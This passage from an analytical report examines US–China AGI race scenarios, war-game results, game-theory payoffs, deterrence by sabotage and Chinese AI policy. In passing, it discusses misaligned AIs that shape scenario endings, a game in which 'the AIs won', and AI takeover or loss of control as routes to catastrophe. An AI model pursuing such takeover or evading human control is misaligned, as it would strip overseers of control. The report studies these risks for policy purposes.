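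*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, takes AGI as given and describes four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to reaching it, only one has it, and both have it. The second phase is dangerous because the country that is behind may see it as its last chance to act. But the report warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't see it. A government might then miss a real breakthrough or panic over one that hasn't happened.

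CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A country would have to turn it into wealth or military power at a cost that made sense compared with the alternatives, and this could fail. If that's right, coming second is less of a disaster than Aschenbrenner feared, and the case for racing regardless of the consequences is weaker. The report's recommendations are still fairly combative. CNAS recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, but it also recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets there first, and run an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from building it. China does the stealing in AI 2027, but CNAS expects that the United States would also consider it if it were behind.

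### What changes when other countries can act

Most of these works treat the rest of the world as a market or a source of allies. The July 2025 scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations give other governments a larger role, particularly in Europe. The five scenarios, each with two endings, differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress levels off, and in whether one actor or several are in charge.

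In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data, and larger models bring smaller and smaller gains. American investment dries up. European governments see a chance to catch up and announce projects worth billions of euros, partly funded by money from the Middle East. By the end of 2025, the best AI company in one EU country almost matches the American and Chinese leaders. By 2027, talk of an arms race has largely faded, because officials and defence analysts no longer believe that AI will provide a decisive military edge. The United States and China are still in a trade war and still invest in AI for hacking, but AI is just one of many things they compete over.

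In one ending of "Plateau", the slowdown continues and people have time to adapt. In the other, an American company releases the weights of a powerful new model with safeguards against misuse. European governments don't want to restrict such models, since few have strong AI companies and they rely on open models to run public services without sending sensitive data abroad. Then a research group removes the safeguards, and criminals use the modified model to attack businesses and city governments around the world. The major powers often ignore the attacks when the victims are in a rival country.

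In the Centre for Future Generations' scenario, the United States, the EU and China eventually pass matching laws against publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is a rare case in which Washington and Beijing adopt the same policy without one of them having won the race. It helps that any violation would be public, whereas an agreement to stop training models in private would be much harder to verify. Cooperation still looks difficult in the scenario, as the next global AI summit attracts mostly Western countries.

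"Big AI" begins with something close to what Anthropic wants, as China falls behind because it lacks hardware. Europe stalls because its governments disagree. After a series of deepfake crises, the United States moves to restrict open models, and a few companies come to dominate the market. In the darker of the two endings, these companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. Anthropic wants "democracies" to hold a commanding lead, but in this ending American companies hold it, which weakens the American government as well as China.

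The American strategy also depends on other countries. Anthropic credits the West's advantage in chips partly to companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments would have to keep cooperating. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian datacentres. This is legal because US export law covers selling chips but not renting them out remotely. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its essay. Even with such a law, Washington would need help from the countries that host the datacentres, and a scenario with only two governments cannot show those countries refusing.

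Some of these countries have begun running exercises of their own. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a wave of cyberattacks by criminals who were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model with government backing. The players had to deal with harm from AI already in use and had no part in the race to AGI. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop in spring 2025. The workshop's report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

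### What people do when they play the governments

A written scenario contains only the decisions its author thought of, but players in a tabletop exercise may make others.

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented exercise about an AI race. Usually, four teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the exercise's creators, said attempts to make it much shorter hadn't worked. It can also be played online, but the creators find playing in person more instructive.

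Over four years, the facilitators ran 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play. They found that races between the teams were destabilising and that good outcomes depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams often reached agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Companies and their governments wanted different things. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, and unexpected crises could completely change a game's direction.

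TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told them this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

In Anthropic's preferred future, tighter chip controls give the US an advantage that deters aggression, whereas in the Paris game a chip ban makes aggression more likely. A total ban is harsher than closing loopholes, though, and the game can't settle the disagreement. The moderator, not a Chinese leader, introduced the greater risk of invasion, so it reflects what the facilitators believe about Beijing. But the game did make the players consider that China might respond with force, a possibility Anthropic's essay doesn't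 discuss.

RAND has run a larger programme called "Day After AGI". Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. In each exercise, players face a crisis and decide what the US president should do.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". It starts with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for government support, claiming it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion.

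Players in these runs had to judge a Chinese timetable that might be unrealistic and a claim from an American company that had an obvious reason to exaggerate. They couldn't easily check either one, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly for itself. Many called for investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

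The players had all read the same intelligence reports but disagreed about how to respond to China. Predd and colleagues trace the disagreement to the players' beliefs. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or slow down China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. This fits the formula above, in which the advice depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on what China is doing.

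Other RAND exercises deal with different dangers. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran "Robot Insurgency" four times with a simulated committee of the president's most senior security officials. Also in *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran "Viral Uplift" ten times with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In that exercise, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Both exercises are more informative about how Washington would handle an emergency than about whether it would race.

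### Who plays China?

RAND's account of "Two Moonshots" doesn't mention a Chinese team. Players learn about China from intelligence reports that the designers wrote, so they can misread Beijing but can't provoke it, reassure it or strike a deal with it. In the Paris game, people did play the governments. They came from government, universities and AI research, but nothing in *TIME*'s description suggests that any of them had served in Beijing.

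*Red Kraken*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes an exercise in which members of two House committees played Washington in a cyber crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. This is more disciplined than asking an American to imagine what Xi Jinping would do. But neither source shows when Chinese leaders would decide to hold back, because doctrine describes how an institution plans to fight and the record of past operations includes only those that were discovered.

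The assumptions given to the Chinese side can determine who wins. A participant in two games run by the AI Futures Project said the humans won easily in one, after a competent US executive who was deeply worried about AI led an international agreement to pause. In the other game, China was the competent and worried government, but it also refused to accept American dominance, and the AIs won easily. The participant noted that China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games are only anecdotal evidence, but they suggest that a competent and worried government in Beijing may not be enough for the humans to win if Washington has most of the compute.

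This limits how much anyone can learn from counting results. Even if the Chinese team raced in 40 of Intelligence Rising's 43 games, that wouldn't mean China had a 93% chance of racing. The games share rules and facilitators, and the players may share ideas about the Communist Party. Running more games would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct a mistake they all share.

Exercises are better at showing that something is possible. If experienced people can't find a way to check a company's claim to have built AGI, real officials may well have the same trouble. If teams that want an agreement keep failing to make it hold, this points to a problem that negotiators should solve in advance. The results are more credible for Washington than for Beijing, because American officials in an American exercise play roles close to their own jobs. It would be useful to run the same game twice,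 once with American China experts playing Beijing and once with retired Chinese officials. If the two groups made very different choices, designers would have to rethink their existing results.

The table compares the main works and exercises using the four questions from the start of this report. Some answers are inferences, because authors rarely say whom a government believes.

| Work or exercise | Who decides? | What do they know? | What do they want? | Whom do they believe? |
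|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | US security officials, who take charge of the project; Communist Party leaders | Both governments grasp late that superintelligence is near | US: a safe lead, then a settlement. China: to catch up and win | Washington comes to believe AI researchers; neither government relies on the other |
| Anthropic | US policymakers set the rules and companies build the models; the Party directs China | Washington knows how China gets round its controls | US: a lasting lead for democracies. China: leadership in AI and control at home | Washington accepts American developers' account of the threat |
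| RAND's eight futures | A few actors or many | Depends on the future | Depends on the future; the authors judge results by US interests | Depends on the future |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Washington | Not whether superintelligence is coming, whether rivals can copy it or whether China is racing | US: to keep its advantage. China: left open | No single forecast |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Plateau" | Companies, open-source developers and governments, including the EU's | AI progress is slowing, though one ending brings a surprise | Useful AI, and later protection from attacks | European governments trust open models until criminals exploit them |
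| Centre for Future Generations, "Big AI" | Increasingly, a few companies | The companies understand their systems best | Companies: profit and control. US: an end to deepfake crises | The public comes to rely on the companies' AI |
| Intelligence Rising | Teams playing governments and companies | What the moderator and other teams reveal | Whatever the players think their side would want | Other teams, but their agreements are fragile |
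| "Two Moonshots" | The US president, on the players' advice | Intelligence about China and one company's claim to have AGI | Some players: to stay ahead. Others: an understanding with China | They doubt both claims and want the government to check for itself |

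## Do the states want dominance or safety, and why does it matter?

A state has a hegemonic motive if it wants dominance over others for its own sake. It has a security motive if it wants to avoid being dominated, which it can achieve without dominating anyone. Scenarios often mix the two. In AI 2027, American officials press on in August 2027 because they fear a catastrophic loss to China. Six months later, in the slowdown ending, the president adopts the slogan "We win, they lose."

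Whether governments want dominance or safety affects what could stop the race. A government that only wanted security would accept a deal in which neither country builds superintelligence, as long as it could check that the other was complying. A government that wanted dominance would see the same deal as a defeat even if compliance were certain. It would hold back only if racing looked too dangerous or too expensive, or if it had no chance of winning.

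### Why outsiders can't easily tell the difference

In the early stages, states that want dominance and states that want safety do much the same things. They build datacentres, train better models, guard the weights and try to slow their rival down. When the Chinese government in AI 2027 sends most of its new chips to a secure site, it might be preparing to dominate or trying not to fall further behind. American export controls on chips look just as ambiguous to the Chinese government.

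This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Each side then treats the other's response as proof of hostility. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparing to attack looks like preparing to defend.

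In AI, preparations for dominance are very hard to tell apart from preparations for safety. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), a news account of the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, explains that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme. Chips, datacentres, electricity and skilled staff all have civilian uses, so finding them doesn't prove there is a secret project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead as well as about each other's aims.

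A state's promises are weak evidence of its aims, since a state that wanted dominance would also claim to be peaceful. A government would be more convincing if it did something that would undermine a secret bid for dominance, such as admitting foreign inspectors to its datacentres. But a frightened government might refuse inspectors too, because they could learn where to aim an attack.

A government's motive can be hard to identify even when a scenario shows the reader what happens inside both governments. In AI 2027's race ending, the president turns down large Chinese concessions because the United States is winning. This suggests a desire for dominance, though a president who only doubted that China would keep its word might also have refused.

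### A worked example

A simple game with made-up numbers illustrates how motives and beliefs combine. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoff to the state making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | 0 |
| **Race** | 10 | 3 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected payoffs are:

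- Hold back: 6*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 6*q*
- Race: 10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 7*q*

Racing gives each state a higher payoff whatever *q* is, so both race and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 6 they'd each get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's newsletter *The Race to AGI* (2025) introduces a study which finds that the United States and China could end up in a prisoner's dilemma over AGI.

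The payoff of 10 represents a strong wish for dominance. Suppose a state instead values dominance at only 5, less than the 6 it gets when both hold back. Racing now pays 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 2*q*, so holding back is at least as good when 6*q* ≥ 3 + 2*q*, or *q* ≥ 0.75. This state would rather not race, but to hold back it needs to be at least 75% confident that its rival will too.

That requires a lot of confidence in a rival. Suppose both states value dominance at 5, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other values it at 10. A state that values dominance at 10 always races, so *q* can't be higher than 70%. Both states therefore race, even though neither wants dominance, and each state's racing looks to the other like evidence that its suspicion was correct.

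The next case returns to the value of 10 but adds a 20% risk of a catastrophe, worth −20 to each state, whenever at least one of them races. If there is no catastrophe, the original payoffs apply.

- Race alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Both race: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−20) = −1.6
- Hold back while the rival races: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−20) = −4
- Both hold back: 6

Holding back is worth 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4, and racing is worth 4*q* − 1.6(1 − *q*) = 5.6*q* − 1.6. Holding back is at least as good when 4.4*q* ≥ 2.4, so the state needs to be about 55% confident that its rival will hold back too. With these numbers, a state that strongly wants dominance but fears a catastrophe is easier to reassure than one that has little interest in dominance and sees no danger. If a state values dominance at 5 and believes that racing carries the 20% risk of catastrophe, the threshold drops to about 29%.

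*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a more elaborate RAND model. In that model, adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate.

The fear has to be strong enough, though. If the risk is *r*, racing alone has an expected payoff of 10(1 − *r*) − 20*r* = 10 − 30*r*, which is more than 6 whenever *r* is below about 13%. A state that wants dominance and puts the risk at 10% will race whatever its rival does, so the outcome depends heavily on how officials form their beliefs about misalignment.

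The example also assumes that a lone racer is as reckless as two competing ones. Aschenbrenner's case for a large lead assumes the opposite, that a country well ahead can be more careful. Suppose a lone racer runs a 10% risk, while two racers still run 20%. Racing alone then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, which beats the 6 from mutual restraint. Holding back while the rival races yields −2, which is still worse than the −1.6 from joining in. Racing is therefore still the better choice whatever the rival does, and the prospect of a safer win gives both countries more reason to race.

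### How rivalry affects safety

Developers can choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that choice mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The higher *μ* is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on cutting corners.

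The model also includes enmity, *e*, which runs from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. So a team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, but as enmity rises to its maximum, a rival's safe victory becomes as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. Its payoff would then be about *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it accepts defeat, where *e* is the level of enmity. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level up to *Δ*/*e*, with a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity,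 the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

Enmity can come from fear as well as from a wish for dominance. A government that expects its rival to crush it would also see the rival's victory as close to a disaster, so in this model two frightened states can be as reckless as two that want dominance.

More teams can increase the danger, particularly when cutting corners matters more than skill. One reason is that the leader is usually less far ahead. When *μ* is 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

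Information can make disaster more likely. Take two teams with *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity. If neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages 1/3. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 50% to 67%. A leader who knows that the race is close has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay in front. Greater openness about AI progress may still be necessary for an agreement, but without one it could make a race more dangerous by showing both sides how close they are.

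The model assumes that teams understand the danger and would use a bigger lead to work on safety. OpenBrain's leaders in AI 2027 are less careful, and treat a growing lead as a reason to keep going. The model also assumes that teams can't negotiate and that the first team to finish wins everything.

### The four premises behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, try to reconstruct the best case for racing before they reject it. For them, a country is racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. They identify four premises:

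1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is racing, or probably will.

A state that wants dominance needs only the first two to have a reason to race, but one that wants security needs all four, because it has little to fear from a rival that isn't trying to build AGI.

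Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the first premise for the sake of argument. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that estimates have since moved earlier. Others doubt that AGI is the right target. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries spread the technology through their economies, not a sprint to a finish line. A supporter of racing can answer that power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a country that waits until AGI is obviously close will start building too late.

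The third premise draws on the fear that an authoritarian state would use its advantage to spread repression and make it permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a rival with such an advantage would be a grave threat. Their objection is that winning wouldn't make a country safe. Besides takeover by a misaligned AI, they list four other ways in which AGI could lead to catastrophe:

- A small group could use an obedient AGI to seize power.
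- A country that expected to lose could start a preventive war.
- Repeated disruptions could wear society down until it collapsed.
- Competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to AI until they no longer had control.

Technical alignment work addresses only the risk of misalignment. Addressing the other risks depends on laws, institutions and agreements between governments, and a race doesn't leave enough time to establish them.

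The best reply in defense of racing is that safety research needs advanced AI. Researchers learn more from studying powerful models than weak ones, and powerful models could do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that if racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level before more dangerous ones replace them. Racing countries would also use most of their AI labour to make AI more capable. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind. The argument they are answering is strongest if AI can soon do most safety research by itself, because a few weeks with such a system might then achieve as much as years of earlier work. Somebody would still have to assign it to that work during a race.

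On the fourth premise, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no race to AGI yet, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many leading models had public weights. Aschenbrenner would answer that Beijing will make an all-out effort once it understands what is at stake. Chinese leaders' public statements don't settle which forecast is right.

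The two sides also disagree about how much one country can influence the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that situation unrealistic, because they think a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In the worked example, this means that *q* depends partly on what the US does. If American restraint would raise it from 40% to 70%, the case for restraint is much stronger than an estimate of China's present intentions would suggest. The supporters of racing have a stronger argument if restraint would hardly change *q*.

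Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their case as a series of payoff tables and stress that only the order of the numbers matters. In the first table, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They then lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks above. Racing is still the better choice whether the other state holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). That changes only when they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for both holding back, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, they raise the payoff for both holding back to 5 because cooperation would bring further benefits.

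They could have weakened the temptation sooner by applying the risks to a lone racer, as the worked example does. As it stands, much of their argument depends on the second premise.

### Does a small lead become decisive?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how a small lead is supposed to bring dominance. The leading country's AI takes over AI research, so progress accelerates and the gap widens. The country then uses its AI to develop and mass-produce new weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences and cyberweapons that can disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Finally, it disarms its rivals with little loss to itself and prevents them from catching up. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be enough.

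Arithmetic gives this some support. Suppose the two countries' AI improves along the same curve, with China three months behind. If capability doubles every year, American AI is about 1.2 times as capable as Chinese AI. If it doubles every month, American AI is eight times as capable. But China still reaches each level three months after the United States, so the United States has to do something decisive in that time.

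Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would make this possible. If AI progresses through many levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Getting far enough ahead is hard because rivals can copy the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means withstanding a determined attack by a major state. A rival can also learn from a public model's outputs, or sabotage the leader's datacentres.

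The main counterargument is that AI may keep finding more efficient ways to train AI, which could open a gap faster than spies can close it, and may also improve the leader's security. RAND has simulated how early advantages in AI might compound, but describes many of the key factors as "deeply uncertain".

An intelligence explosion would help the leading country only if that country kept control of its AI. Faster progress makes losing control more likely, so the country may not benefit from the conditions that would widen its lead the most.

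A better AI model doesn't by itself give a country more tanks or electricity. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and wider political effects. Loss of control or political upheaval at home could leave the country that built AGI weaker than before. Including these possibilities makes CNAS's account more useful for planning than the assumption that whoever has AGI wins, although it doesn't predict which effect would be largest.

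In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why people who expect a narrow lead in AI to bring military domination pay so little attention to manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. The question is serious because China is strong in manufacturing. Supporters of racing would reply that AI could design robots and factories that make existing industry obsolete. That might be true eventually, but the leader would need to build them before its rival caught up.

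AI 2027 supports the idea of a decisive lead less strongly than its American characters do. Despite OpenBrain's advantages, the United States does not defeat China in either ending before the two governments sign a peace agreement. Misaligned AIs shape both agreements, so the endings don't clearly show what a lead would achieve under human control.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage, because a country that can destroy its enemy's cities even after losing a war is very difficult to dominate. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome this obstacle with better sensors and thousands of missile interceptors. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle against them. The attack would have to work almost perfectly, and the attacker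 couldn't test the whole plan in advance.

A lead could be very dangerous without being decisive. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government that wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were vulnerable might be quicker to use them in a crisis.

### Could the second-strongest side defend itself?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also questions the idea of a decisive advantage. He argues that AI 2027 gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, which he finds inconsistent with a world that has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors in buildings.

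His main example is the biological attack that kills nearly everyone in the race ending. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate detection and quarantine by a factor of three, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. One measles case infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so with these defences it would infect about one person at most. The defences wouldn't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already held a strong position might not attack if the attack had a high chance of partly failing.

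Buterin's three conditions are that the leading AI must not control everyone's physical security, must not be able to hack all their defences at once, and must not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. AI 2027's race ending fails at least the first, because by 2030 both countries have replaced their AIs with Consensus-1 and no independent second-strongest AI remains. This is a good defence of the story's internal logic, but it also supports Buterin's wider point that handing everything to one AI is dangerous.

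He seems overconfident in places. He concedes that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones), and that many of the measures may be unrealistic on a short timeline. A government would have to pay for them before it saw an attack, and fitting an air filter in every school would take much longer than having an AI design one.

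Even partial defences could change a government's choice. In the version of the worked example where dominance is worth 5 and there is no risk of catastrophe, holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If better defences raise that to 2, holding back is worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q*, while racing is still worth 3 + 2*q*. The state now needs to be only 50% confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 75%. Such defences help a state that wants security, and they don't threaten anyone, so they partly solve the security dilemma. They do much less to discourage a state that still values dominance at 10 from racing.

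### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain states whatever their motives, called mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The paper accepts that a country that alone had superintelligence could overwhelm the others, and concludes that the others wouldn't let it get that far. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, no country would try to build superintelligence because each would know that its rivals would disable the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missile strikes on datacentres.

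This approach is attractive because nobody has to work out what Beijing or Washington really wants. A government that wanted to dominate the world and a cautious one would both hold back because their projects wouldn't survive.

Deterrence works, however, only if each government believes its rival considers superintelligence dangerous enough to attack over. A government that expected AGI to bring ordinary economic growth might not take the threat seriously, and could continue development until its rival attacked. Sabotage also would not stop progress permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving, so developers would eventually be able to use less conspicuous datacentres.

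The milder forms of attack may also stop working. If both countries isolated their datacentres as thoroughly as China isolates its main site in AI 2027, only missile strikes would be left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that situation dangerously unstable, but they don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war. They think deterrence might allow more time for safety research and negotiation.

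Deterrence also depends on reliable intelligence. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a datacentre training a superintelligence may look like one that serves ordinary customers. A government could bomb the wrong datacentre, or fail to notice that a superintelligence was being trained until the training had finished.

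## Does China's government behave as the scenarios assume?

AI 2027 and similar scenarios make five assumptions about China's government, any of which could be true without the others. They assume that its leaders come to see AGI as near and decisive, pool the country's AI companies and compute in one national project, steal what they can't build, could act against Taiwan because of AI, and would accept a pause if they were frightened enough.

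### Do Chinese leaders think AGI is near and decisive?

China's main AI policy aims to spread the use of AI rather than to build AGI first. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a detailed plan for its AI+ initiative. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) describes targets for putting AI applications into 90% of large parts of the economy within five years. The initiative is modelled on Internet+, a mid-2010s campaign in which the central government signalled what it wanted and left the details to local governments and private investors.

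The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, keeps to this approach but adds a call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It interprets "exploring" to mean that Beijing isn't convinced scaling up today's models is the only route. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviews all 30 of the plan's mentions of AI and finds no sign of a near-term timeline for AGI. Four months after the plan was approved, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), in which he called AI a new engine of economic growth but didn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

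Specialists disagree even about how to read the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think outsiders make too much of this ambiguity. Their *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation* puts the term first in a list of misconceptions.

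ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from early 2025, presents the wider disagreement as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer points out that in spring 2023 the Politburo, a small group of top Party leaders, stressed the development of AGI. The Skeptic replies that the Party's newspaper later explained the term as AI that can do multiple tasks, and that the industry ministry, which listed AGI alongside the metaverse, aimed for datacentres with just 1,024 chips in its follow-up projects.

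They also argue about money. The Believer cites a Bank of China programme to put 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) into AI over five years. The Skeptic replies that this is $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, an American datacentre project, and that the Chinese money must also fund robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, mainly because it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon.

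The Believer fits Chinese companies better. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the ultimate goal. But they may not mean the same thing by AGI as AI 2027's characters do. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese developers generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company could pursue that kind of AGI for profit without expecting the winner to dominate the world.

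*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) makes the most detailed case that China has a state-backed AGI drive. It argues that China and the United States are racing to AGI, but that Chinese state institutes are also trying a different route. In Wuhan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei are putting AI into local industry, while a Peking University group is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people for testing policies. The developers hope that an AI that learns by acting in a realistic environment, with values the Party has chosen, will gradually become general.

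Hannas and colleagues show convincingly that these institutes want AGI and have state funding. But the researchers rely heavily on the institutes' own statements, and an institute that depends on grants has good reason to describe a smart-city project as a step towards AGI. The computing power is also modest. Wuhan's main AI centre had 400 petaflops in September 2024. An Nvidia H100, an American chip from 2022, performs about one petaflop in the arithmetic commonly used for training, so the centre had the equivalent of about 400 H100s. Even the 30 exaflops projected for the whole city in 2025 would equal only about 30,000, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips. These comparisons are rough because computing centres don't all count operations in the same way.

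If the Wuhan approach did work, the race might depend less on huge clusters and stolen language models than it does in AI 2027, and American chip controls might matter less.

By contrast, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects doubts about AI from Chinese officials, economists and scientists. The chief engineer of the country's internet regulator said large models were overhyped and still far from being real production tools. Others worried about unemployment, bad debts and provinces all building the same things. Fu calls scepticism about large language models the prevailing consensus, but the survey he cites for this dates from March 2023, before China had released its first chatbot.

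Zhu Songchun appears as evidence for both sides. He is the chief scientist of the institute behind the social simulator, and Fu quotes him complaining that the AI field is exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance. Zhu wants AGI but doubts that large language models will lead to it. Other Chinese experts who dismiss large language models may also still favour an AGI programme, so the number of such sceptics doesn't show how many people oppose one.

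### What secrecy hides

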